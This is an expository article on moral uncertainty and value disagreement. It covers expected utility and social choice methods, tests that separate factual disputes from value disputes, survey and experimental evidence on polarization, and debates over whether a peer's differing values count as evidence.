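# Moral uncertainty and radical disagreement about values

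## What it means to disagree about values

A value disagreement is a conflict between people about what is better or worse that would remain even if they agreed on all the facts, so better evidence cannot settle it. Philosophers study such conflicts in ethics and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Economists and political theorists study them in social choice theory, which covers how a group can turn its members' rankings into one decision. Moral uncertainty, a related subject, is one person's doubt about which values are right.

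*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that must decide whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know everything relevant about the effects. The tax would make people alive now worse off but, by slowing climate change, make future people better off. The members lack a way to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive today, and more research on the climate or the economy would not provide one.

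### Value systems

A value system is a way of ranking outcomes or acts as better and worse. A person can hold one without spelling it out. A moral theory can state one explicitly, as the simplest form of utilitarianism does by ranking acts according to the total wellbeing they produce.

Something has terminal value for a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it leads to. A minister may want a carbon tax because it would cut emissions, want lower emissions because they would keep the climate stable, and want a stable climate because people live better in one. If the minister has no further reason for wanting people to live well, that is a terminal value. Two ministers who share every terminal value can still disagree about the tax if one of them doubts that it would cut emissions.

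MacAskill and colleagues use the word "choiceworthiness" for how strongly a moral theory favours an act, all things considered. The term deliberately covers more than how good the act's results are. For example, on a theory that forbids lying, a lie can be less choiceworthy than the truth even when the lie would turn out better for everyone.

Value systems also differ in how much information their rankings contain. As MacAskill and colleagues read Kant's ethics, murder is less choiceworthy than lying, which is less choiceworthy than failing to help someone in need. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to help. Such a ranking is merely ordinal, meaning that it orders the options but has no distances between them. Some rankings contain even less information because they leave certain pairs of options unranked.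 Others do have distances, and the standard way to measure them uses gambles.

### How gambles turn a ranking into numbers

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. People can rank lotteries just as they rank outcomes. Someone might prefer this lottery to a guaranteed $150, but prefer a guaranteed $190 to the lottery.

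In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's ranking of gambles meets four conditions, numbers can represent it. The conditions are:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the person ranks A at least as high as C.
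- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability *p* at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.

The numbers form a utility function, *U*. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

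EU = *p*₁*U*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*U*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙU*(*xₙ*)

A person who meets the four conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The continuity condition provides a way to find the numbers. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility.

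The philosopher Frank Jackson's medical case shows what the numbers mean. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of 100 to a full cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90, while B and C each have 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should prescribe A.

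Valuing the partial cure at 90 implies that it is exactly as good as a 95% chance of a full cure with a 5% chance of death, since 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 90. Most doctors would think a 5% risk of death far too high to accept for clear skin, so they would have to value the partial cure much closer to 100.

If we add 100 to each of the three utilities and divide by 200, death becomes 0, the partial cure 0.95 and the full cure 1. Drug A still ranks first, with 0.95 against 0.5 for each of the other two, and the ranking of every other gamble over these outcomes also stays the same. In general, if *U* represents a ranking, so does *kU* + *c*, for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and an outcome isn't "twice as good" as another just because its number is twice as large. Differences between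 utilities can be meaningfully compared, however. On both of Jill's scales, the step from death to a partial cure is 19 times as large as the step from a partial cure to a full one.

Moral theories can get their numbers in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues consider a form of utilitarianism on which saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, so the second life saved adds as much choiceworthiness as the first. Adding up wellbeing does not by itself imply this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian could rank guaranteed outcomes by total welfare and still be cautious about risk, in which case an outcome with twice the welfare would have less than twice the utility.

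The method is also limited because some theories do not meet its conditions. Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, breaks the continuity condition, and so does a rule that judges every gamble by its worst possible outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) assume in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that every theory they consider meets the conditions. They admit that this is awkward, because a person may partly believe a theory that does not.

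The arbitrary scale matters most when there are two people. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for a holiday by the sea and 0 for one in the mountains, and Ben's are 0 and 2. Adding them gives the mountains 2 and the sea 1. But utilities of 10 and 0 represent Ann's preferences equally well, and with those numbers the sea wins by 10 to 2. The sum is meaningful only if Ann's and Ben's utilities have a common unit, and their choices among gambles do not determine one. The same problem arises when one person weighs two moral theories against each other.

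### One person in doubt and several people in conflict

In the version of the carbon tax case above, every minister is unsure how much future people count. Suppose instead that half the ministers are certain that future people count as much as anyone, and the other half are certain that the living come first. These ministers disagree about values, but none of them is morally uncertain.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the difference with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She splits her credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, between four moral views. She gives 0.4 to the view that only human welfare matters, 0.3 to the view that vertebrate welfare also matters, 0.1 to the view that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 0.2 to an absolute prohibition on eating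 pork. The pie is permissible only on the first view. The linguine is permissible on the second and fourth, and the curry on the third and fourth.

In a second version of the case, four friends take Kira's place. They have to order one dish to share, and each is certain of one of the four views. The dishes and rankings are the same, but instead of credences there are four people, each with a claim to be heard.

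Both situations involve a set of conflicting rankings and a single choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe moral uncertainty as a conflict between internal parts of a person, where "only the agent as a whole can act". MacAskill and colleagues formalize the likeness by replacing individuals with moral theories and individual utility with choiceworthiness. They then ask which methods from social choice theory still work. This is useful in practice because social choice theory has decades of results about how to combine rankings.

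The likeness is imperfect, most obviously in the weights. A theory counts in proportion to someone's credence in it, and a good argument can properly reduce that credence to almost nothing. But a citizen keeps their vote even if the neighbours have heard a good argument against their opinions. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by comparing moral uncertainty to weighted voting, in which some voters have more votes than others. That comparison allows for unequal weights, but it doesn't address why people usually get equal weight, which is that a person who is outvoted has to live with the result and may have a complaint about it. A theory can't be harmed in this way, so Kira does not harm the view that only humans matter by ordering the curry.

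People can also lie about what they want in order to get more of it. Designers of voting systems worry a lot about this, but someone unsure which moral theory is right already knows what each theory recommends. People can also walk out of a negotiation, so there is usually a definite outcome if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that there is no obvious equivalent when one person is weighing several theories, because bargaining is then only a metaphor.

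Kira also differs from her four friends in being unsure. She wants to eat whatever is in fact right to eat, and she would welcome an argument that settled the matter. Her friends each think they already know, so they aren't looking for the answer, though they may want a fair procedure or peace at the table.

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, observe that moral uncertainty and moral disagreement have been studied in two separate research programmes. One is about what an individual should do when unsure about morality. The other, public reason liberalism, is about which laws a government may enforce when reasonable people disagree about morality. The two problems become hard to separate when a group has to act. Barrett and Schmidt ask whether a government should use the credences of a particular person, the credences that it would be rational to have,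 or some combination of everyone's. The last option treats the spread of opinion in a population like one person's degrees of belief. If 60% of people in a country were certain of one view and 40% were certain of its opposite, the country would count as 60% sure of the first view, even though everyone in it was certain.

Some philosophers think moral doubt poses no special problem of choice. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold, in different versions, that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on what the person believes about them. Harman argues that if it did depend on those beliefs, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing. Barrett and Schmidt call a similar position in politics the first-order approach. On this approach, one finds the correct moral theory, applies it, and treats other people's dissent as one more fact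 that affects which laws will work.

The usual reply is that people have to choose even though nobody has a reliable way to find out which principles are true. MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most likely that animal welfare has no moral value, but she finds it plausible that it does. Ordering the foie gras seems to be some kind of mistake, even if animals turn out not to matter, because the risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other. If that is right, moral doubt is relevant to what people should choose. But Jane gives up nothing by ordering the risotto, so the case doesn't show what she should do if she much preferred the foie gras.

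### The grant-maker's choice

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a choice in which each side has more to lose. A grant-maker can fund only one of three applications. The first, Cash, would give money unconditionally to poor communities. The second, Leaflets, would promote veganism. The third, Disease, would try to eradicate from one area an infection that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. The example involves two utilitarian value systems, one that counts the welfare of every sentient creature and one that counts only human welfare.

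| | Cash | Leaflets | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species count | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Only humans count | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a utility function with its own arbitrary scale, so the two 10s under Cash do not mean that the two views value Cash equally, and multiplying the whole second row by 100 would change nothing of substance. The numbers represent each view's judgements about gambles. On the all-species view, Disease is halfway up the scale, which means that funding it is exactly as good as tossing a fair coin between Leaflets and Cash. On the humans-only view, Disease is nearly at the top, and funding it is as good as a 90% chance of Cash and a 10% chance of Leaflets.

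The table can describe both kinds of problem, whether one grant-maker has some credence in each view or two trustees of the same fund are each certain of a different one. In both cases, the conflict is over whether animals' welfare has terminal value. There is no dispute about how many people would change their diet after reading a leaflet, or about what that would mean for animals.

The Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too, can be applied without a common unit. In their original version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt include a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals. It scores −50 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. Cash is better on both views, so the principle rules out the fourth application. This requires comparing scores only within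 each row, so rescaling the rows doesn't change the result. A stronger form of the principle, which is the one that applies to Jane's dinner, also rejects an option when another is better on one view and equal on the rest.

The Pareto principle also rules out some gambles. Suppose the two trustees agree to a lottery with a 60% chance of funding Cash and a 40% chance of funding Leaflets. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 on the all-species view and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on the humans-only view. Disease scores 15 and 9, so it is better than the lottery on both views. But the principle does not rank any of the three applications above another, because the two views disagree about which is better in every pair.

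## Telling a conflict of values from a conflict about facts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt could stipulate that their two views differ only on the value of animal welfare. In real disputes, people usually disagree about both facts and values, and they may not know which of the two prevents agreement.

### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, for example about whether their wedding anniversary is in June or July. They disagree in attitude when they cannot both get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes his example of John, whose mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play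 anyway.

Most moral arguments involve disagreement about both values and facts. In Stevenson's example, a union wants higher wages and the company opposes them. They may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Stevenson thought that attitudes determine when such a dispute ends. It continues if the two sides agree on every fact but still have different aims, and it ends once they want the same wage, even if they never agree about the cost of living.

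A disagreement in attitude can come from a disagreement about facts rather than values. The company might oppose the rise only because it expects to go bankrupt, and the union might drop its demand if it expected the same.

Stevenson also held that a moral judgement consists at least partly of an attitude. Moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, usually see moral disagreement as a conflict of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. On the realist view, one of them must be mistaken. Stevenson and the realists can both still separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, as long as "facts" means non-moral facts, such as what happens to animals on farms.

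### Fixing the facts

One way to tell the two apart is to ask both parties what they would want done if one side's version of the facts were true, and then what they would want done if the other side's were. If they agree with each other both times, their dispute was about facts. If they disagree even once, at least part of it is about values.

In *Utilitarians and disability activists*, the philosopher Amanda Askell similarly examines five objections that disability activists raise against utilitarianism, a view she leans towards, and asks which of them reflect a genuine disagreement.

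Some of the objections to utilitarianism come mostly from confusion. Utilitarians count a condition as harmful only if it tends to lower welfare, either by itself or because other people mistreat those who have it, so it is a mistake to object that they think all disabilities are bad. Whether deafness lowers welfare is a factual question, and the benefits of belonging to a strong deaf community might outweigh any loss. Another objection is that utilitarians think disabled people's lives are less valuable. Askell replies that "value" has two senses. A life may contain less welfare because of chronic pain, or even a stubbed toe, without that person's welfare counting for less.

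The objection that utilitarians want to get rid of all disabilities is also partly a confusion, but it points to a real difference in values. Askell imagines Tom, who has been blind from birth and is somewhat worse off for it. Surgery to give him sight would cost $100, and assistance that would make him just as happy would cost $200. Tom has no preference between the two, and his welfare would be the same either way, so the choice depends on whether the diversity that a blind person adds to society is worth the extra $100. People who think it is will choose assistance over surgery.

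Two utilitarians could disagree about Tom without disagreeing about values. Utilitarians can value diversity for its effects, since a society may work better if its members have different qualities and views, and the two could disagree about the size of those effects. Askell's other example removes this possibility by comparing a happy, well-functioning alien society that is completely homogeneous with a varied society that is just as happy and works just as well. Utilitarians have to say that neither is better, so anyone who prefers the varied society values diversity for its own sake. Askell thinks disability activists probably do, and that this affects their views on hard cases such as embryo selection, but this is a guess about what they would say.

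The test can also mislead. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, points out that some apparently factual claims contain moral judgements. Both sides of the abortion debate agree that killing a person is seriously wrong, but their dispute over whether a fetus is a person is still a moral one, because people's moral views usually affect what they are willing to call a person. Smyth also quotes Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot who doubted that Jews were human because they denied the divinity of Christ. They did deny it, so correcting his factual beliefs would not have changed his mind.

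People's stated reasons may also not be their real ones. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches "because they spread disease" would probably still want to if cockroaches turned out to be harmless. People on both sides of the death penalty debate argue about whether it deters crime, but Smyth suspects that most supporters would still think the worst criminals deserve to die if they learned that it didn't.

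To show how much this could matter, Smyth supposes that 75% of moral beliefs come from gut feeling. Both beliefs in a disagreement would then come from gut feeling about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and neither would about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Only in that 6% could differences over facts definitely explain the disagreement. The 75% is an assumption, however, and so is the independence of the two people's beliefs. A gut feeling also isn't necessarily a terminal value, because the person might disown it after thinking about it.

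### How fundamental the differences are

Scott Alexander's *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) opposes the view that value disagreements make cooperation impossible or nearly impossible. On that view, two people who both want to help poor countries but disagree about whether foreign aid works can remain allies while they find out. If instead one of them thinks a country should look after only its own citizens, learning whether aid works would not resolve their disagreement. Alexander quotes the blogger Ozy, who judges about half the country to be evil by Ozy's own values. Ozy would avoid open war, but wants to shame these people out of expressing their values and to teach their children different ones.

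Alexander argues that people are too quick to see a difference in fundamental values, because behaviour that seems alien can come from familiar values combined with unusual beliefs. The September 11 hijackers, for example, might have shared all of Alexander's values but believed that their religion was literally true, that the West was destroying it and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising. But Alexander also treats the belief that this religion encoded a "uniquely socially beneficial" way of life as a belief about facts. What counts as beneficial depends partly on one's values, so this example has the same problem as the word "person" in the abortion debate.

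The principles people state are also a poor guide to what they value. Few people who say foreigners matter as much as fellow citizens want to spend most of the budget of Medicaid, the US health programme for the poor, on clinics in Africa. Some people who say a country should help only its own citizens still donate after foreign disasters. Alexander describes attitudes to foreign aid as a bell curve, with a few very consistent people at each end and no clear point where allies become enemies.

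Political views can also change quickly. Alexander estimates that half of the liberals who could not understand opposition to immigration in 2018 had opposed it themselves ten years earlier. But Alexander admits that the survey behind this claim asked about immigrants' hard work and talents, which is a question of fact.

Alexander does accept that some differences are fundamental. One was with a former girlfriend who shared almost all of Alexander's political and social views but thought it morally good to create extra happy people. They debated this about a dozen times without getting closer to agreement. Another is with environmentalists who are horrified at the idea of trading away half of all species, even if nobody cared about the lost species.

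As Alexander concedes, a gradual difference in values is still a difference, and a government has to choose a particular amount of foreign aid. The argument therefore allows for many value disagreements but gives reasons to doubt that they divide people neatly into two political camps. Even where they do, people with opposed values can often gain by trading with each other.

### What surveys and experiments show

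Political opponents disagree about facts as well as policies. *Political polarization over factual beliefs* reports that 84% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans accept that human activity causes climate change. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), 80% of Americans thought that the two parties' voters disagree about basic facts. Such surveys cannot show whether factual beliefs cause the policy disagreements, because people may adopt whatever beliefs suit their side.

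Experiments can change people's factual beliefs and measure whether their policy views change too. The economists Haaland and Roth gave some Americans hiring statistics for applicants with white-sounding and black-sounding names, and others the statistics for white-sounding names only. The information brought beliefs about the extent of discrimination closer together, but support for policies to help Black Americans did not converge in the same way. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reuses data from 1,539 people in this experiment.

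A 2025 experiment, *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, had a similar result. In it, 935 climate sceptics read either a newspaper article on climate change or a control article, assigned at random. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07. If the index is a simple average, the other three measures rose by an average of about 0.02.

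In an older study of 354 students, *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults*, some participants learned how many gun owners support background checks and waiting periods. Their estimates of this support were more than one standard deviation higher than those of the other students, but their own support was only 4% to 7% higher. This is a weak test, because the students already broadly favoured gun safety policies, and what gun owners think is little evidence of whether the policies work.

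We would expect these results if people disagree because their values differ, but the results could also occur if everyone had the same values. Each experiment corrects only one of the many beliefs that a policy view depends on. Someone can learn that employers often discriminate and still doubt that a particular policy would stop them.

Psychologists have also tried to measure values directly. According to moral foundations theory, which *Partisan Animosity as Blame* summarizes, liberals give more moral weight to harm and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives give more to loyalty, authority and purity. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), argue instead that both groups want to protect the vulnerable but disagree about who is vulnerable. They ran 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the University at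 Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026). Liberals saw minorities and the environment as much more vulnerable than powerful people or religious symbols, while conservatives saw all four as about equally vulnerable. These judgements usually explained the link between ideology and moral views better than moral foundations did.

If vulnerability is a factual matter, this suggests that left and right share more values than they seem to. But the researchers asked about vulnerability to harm, "mistreatment" and "victimization". An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, describes the last two as terms people often use when someone suffers from unjust treatment, and what counts as unjust is a moral question. It is also hard to think of a fact that would settle whether a Bible can be a victim. All participants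 in the earlier version were in the United States, and most samples were not nationally representative.

Moral dilemmas come closer to holding the facts constant, because everyone reads the same description of each choice's consequences. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes three studies of American and British online workers in which liberals' judgements were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives', but the two groups did not differ in their sensitivity to moral norms. If participants believed the descriptions, this suggests that the two groups' values partly differ.

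People can also overestimate how much their values differ. Around Brazil's 2022 elections, researchers told supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro how many people in each camp favoured legalizing abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. It was a minority in both. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports that each side then rated the other about 5 to 7 points more likeable and about 8 points more intelligent.

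The World Values Survey compares values across countries and over time. Its main trend is that as societies industrialize and then move to knowledge-based economies, their values generally shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" and from "survival" to "self-expression" (Forethought, *Convergence and Compromise*, 2025). The survey shows that values change with circumstances, but it does not hold factual beliefs constant, so it cannot show whether people changed their values because they learned something, became richer or felt pressure to conform.

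### Whether reflection would remove the rest

People who agree on the facts may still disagree because of bias, self-interest or a lack of careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even under the best conditions human inquirers could hope for.

Many moral realists expect few disagreements to be radical. Richard Boyd thought that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement about ordinary moral questions. David Brink added that most people have not reflected systematically on their moral beliefs. Moral philosophers have done so and still disagree, but Derek Parfit replied that secular moral reasoning has a short history. On this view, religion held back ethics as it once held back science, and ethics may yet converge as science has.

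Some evidence suggests that not all moral disagreements come from factual ones. In a 1954 study, Richard Brandt found moral differences between the Hopi people and white Americans that he thought factual beliefs could not explain. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich point to a "culture of honor" in the American South, where white people are more accepting of violent responses to insults than white Northerners are. One explanation is that many Southern settlers descended from herders, who needed a reputation for retaliation to protect their cattle. No obvious factual mistake explains the difference. But nobody has shown that it would survive careful reflection, and Doris and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

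Forethought argues that values would probably not converge even under good conditions. People with different terminal values agree today on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both favour curing diseases. But with much better technology, the first might want to create lives of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might see as nearly worthless. People also agree partly because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

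Forethought also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and walk 10 metres will still be close to each other, whichever way they go. After 100 miles, even a one-degree difference in direction would put them about 1.7 miles apart. The analogy holds only if nothing draws them to the same destination, and realists can reply that moral truth does.

Forethought argues that moral realism would make shared beliefs more likely but might not make people act on them. The correct view could strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some may avoid learning the truth, just as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If they don't, people may accept the truth but not act on it. *An Alternative to Relativism* goes further, arguing that people with no cognitive shortcomings could disagree about moral truth even if it is the same for everyone.

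According to subjectivism, what is right depends on what a person prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection. People start with different preferences and may also choose different ways to reflect, for example by giving more weight to their intuitions or to simple principles. Forethought argues that even two people who became utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best. Advice from superintelligent AI could correct people's factual and logical mistakes without removing these differences. People might converge if there were a single correct way to reflect, but subjectivists usually doubt that any way is objectively correct.

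Forethought asks whether people would want the same long-term future, which requires much more agreement than most present-day policies do. Alexander and the former girlfriend could vote the same way in every election, but they might never agree on how many people there should be in the distant future.

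## Whether another person's values are evidence against your own

When argument fails, as it did between Scott Alexander and a former girlfriend, people often dismiss the other side's values. This can mean refusing to treat the other person's opinion as evidence against their own, giving the other value system a credence of exactly zero, or denying its holders a say in joint decisions. Denying people a say is a question of fairness, since someone can be sure that a neighbour's values are wrong and still think the neighbour should have a vote.

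A person can also give a moral view some credence without treating someone else's belief in it as evidence. Someone might think a view has one chance in a thousand of being right and learn nothing from meeting a person who holds it, just as meeting another astrologer is little evidence for astrology.

### Why a credence of zero is permanent

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a credence when new evidence arrives. For a moral view H and a piece of evidence E, it is:

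P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence in H before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The left-hand side is the new credence in H. If P(H) is zero, the new credence is also zero, however strongly the evidence supports H.

Suppose one person gives a view a credence of one in a million and another gives it zero. Both then find three independent pieces of evidence, each 1,000 times as probable if the view is right as if it is wrong. The first person's credence rises to about 0.001, then to 0.5, then to 0.999, while the second person's stays at zero. A credence of 1 is just as permanent, and anyone who gives their own value system a credence of 1 gives every rival zero.

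A credence of zero suits only views that no evidence could support, such as a self-contradictory one. Evidence could support most views that people find absurd. A slaveholder who gave zero credence to the view that slavery is wrong could never have raised that credence by Bayes' rule, whatever he read or saw. A very small positive credence would have expressed almost the same confidence while allowing evidence to change his mind.

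Even a tiny credence in a moral view can dominate a decision if enough is at stake according to that view. Some people may want to round the credence down to zero for this reason, but a problem for methods of choosing gives us no reason to think the view is false.

Bayes' rule does not determine how large the positive credence should be or what counts as evidence for a moral view. One possible piece of evidence is that other thoughtful people hold the view.

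### The equal weight view

How much another person's opinion should count depends on how reliable they are. An epistemic peer is someone roughly as reliable as you, but *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) distinguishes two definitions. The first requires peers to have the same evidence and be equally intelligent, skilled and unbiased, while the second requires only that they be equally likely to be right. A professional mathematician is better at mathematics than most people but no more likely to be right about 4 × 12, so only the second definition makes them peers on that question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) uses a version of the second definition, on which someone is your peer about a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed about it.

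Elga holds that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose Mia and Leo watch a long series of horse races, and Mia thinks beforehand that they are equally good at judging which horse won. Sometimes she is confident that one horse won and he is equally confident that another did. If Mia could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time, then after 100 such disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times and Leo about 30. She would conclude that she was a much better judge than Leo, although nobody had checked any results. Elga finds this absurd, and it would be absurd even if Mia were the better judge, because comparing her answers with Leo's gives her no evidence of that.

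The general rule is that after a disagreement, a person's probability of being right should equal what it was before they reasoned about the issue, conditional on the circumstances of the dispute:

P(I am right), after = P(I am right | we disagree in these circumstances), before

"Before" can mean with one's own reasoning about the question set aside, so someone who made up their mind years before meeting a friend can still ask which of the two would be more likely to get such a question right. Circumstances can favour one side. If Mia knows that Leo can't think straight in hot weather, and would have expected to be right in 80% of their hot-weather disputes, then she should be 80% sure that she is right when one occurs.

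The same rule explains when an answer is too absurd to take seriously. Suppose Mia and Leo split the bill for a modest dinner. She calculates that each owes $28, and he calculates $280. Before doing the sum, Mia thought that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. But she would also have thought that if Leo's answer struck her as insane, the mistake was probably his. It does, so she can stay confident in $28. She would lose this reason for confidence if Leo found her answer equally insane and each of them had been wrong in about half of their past disputes of that kind.

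In moral disputes, each side tends to find the other's view appalling. These disputes are harder to resolve than one over a bill, because no receipt or calculator can show how often each side's sense of absurdity has been right. Finding someone's values outrageous is therefore a weak reason to discount them, unless you have another reason to trust your own outrage over theirs.

### Ann, Beth and the question of who is a peer

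The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that we should regard other people as our peers on moral questions, because no uncontroversial test shows who gets them right. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, works out what would follow if we also gave our peers' views the same weight as our own. Going by a 2014 Gallup poll, an American who treated all other Americans as peers would more or less suspend judgement on abortion and physician-assisted suicide. They would also have to become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority thinks so. Sherman, who tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with cloning, would have to adopt the opposite view and hold it more confidently.

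Elga avoids these results by denying that people usually count their moral opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. To decide how much weight to give Beth's opinion, Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth would be to get the question right.

Ann still has her views on related questions she has discussed with Beth: whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth is therefore not Ann's peer on this question, however clever and well informed Beth is. By contrast, if they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could judge Beth's arithmetic by her training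 and past results without relying on any disputed answer.

Disagreement can make a person more confident in her own view. Suppose Ann is 70% sure that abortion is permissible and thinks that Beth gets such questions wrong four times in five, whichever answer is correct. When Beth says it is impermissible, Bayes' rule raises Ann's credence that it is permissible to 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90%. Beth could reason the same way about Ann, in which case the disagreement would make both of them more confident.

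An obvious objection is that Ann begs the question. She trusts Beth's judgment less because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls and rights, but Beth disputes Ann's views on those too. On this objection, Ann should treat all these issues as a single dispute and set aside her views on them, so she could no longer use those views against Beth.

Elga replies that once Ann has set so much aside, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's reliability. Someone who knows Jennifer Lopez from both tabloids and personal meetings can say what they would think of her without the tabloids, but not what they would think of her without their belief that the Earth exists, because too many other beliefs depend on it. Ann's ethical and political outlook is similarly entangled with her opinion of Beth. She may still admire Beth's mathematics, etiquette or taste in films, but she has also set aside her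 views on whether those talents go with good moral judgement. Because Ann has no prior opinion of Beth's reliability for the equal weight view to apply to, the view does not require her to suspend judgement.

This reply means that Ann need not give up her view, but it doesn't show that she is more likely than Beth to be right about the cluster. It also applies only to very deep disagreements. If the two friends shared most of their political outlook and differed only on abortion and a few related issues, Ann might well count Beth as a peer or nearly one, and would then have to move her view towards Beth's. Elga thinks people should defer to each other much more than they do.

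### Setiya's stranger

The equal weight view is one of the conciliatory views, on which disagreement with a peer should often make people less confident. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, identifies a principle behind these views called Independence. When someone disagrees with me about a claim, I should judge how reliable their opinion is without using the reasoning behind my own. Otherwise anyone, even a non-expert facing a whole profession, could argue that their claim is true, that those who disagree are therefore wrong, and that the disagreement can be ignored.

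Christensen compares disagreement to a drug trial. A volunteer knows there is a 50% chance that they have taken a pill that impairs algebraic reasoning without their noticing. They should be less sure of their answer to an algebra problem, even if the working feels clear. A peer's disagreement is likewise a sign that one's own reasoning may have gone wrong, and one can't rule this out by noting how clear the reasoning feels.

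The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks that conciliatory views of disagreement go badly wrong in ethics. He imagines meeting a stranger who agrees with us about everything outside ethics but has shocking values. The stranger might think, for example, that people should be utterly selfish, or should maximize total happiness no matter who is harmed. If the stranger is a peer, conciliatory views imply that we should become agnostic about who is right. Setiya objects that "we should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them".

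Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, agrees that we should not defer, but denies that we have any reason to count the stranger as a peer. Under Independence, I can't use my disputed moral views to show that the stranger is either unreliable or reliable. The more we disagree about, the more I have to set aside, and the less evidence remains that the stranger is as likely as I am to be right. Agreement about geography or arithmetic is little evidence of good moral judgement.

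Disagreement is weaker evidence against my moral views when the other person and I share less common ground. I should be most worried by disagreement with a friend who shares all my moral views except on abortion, less by disagreement with a political opponent who also disagrees with me about many other moral matters, and least by disagreement with Vavova's Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who rejects every moral view I hold.

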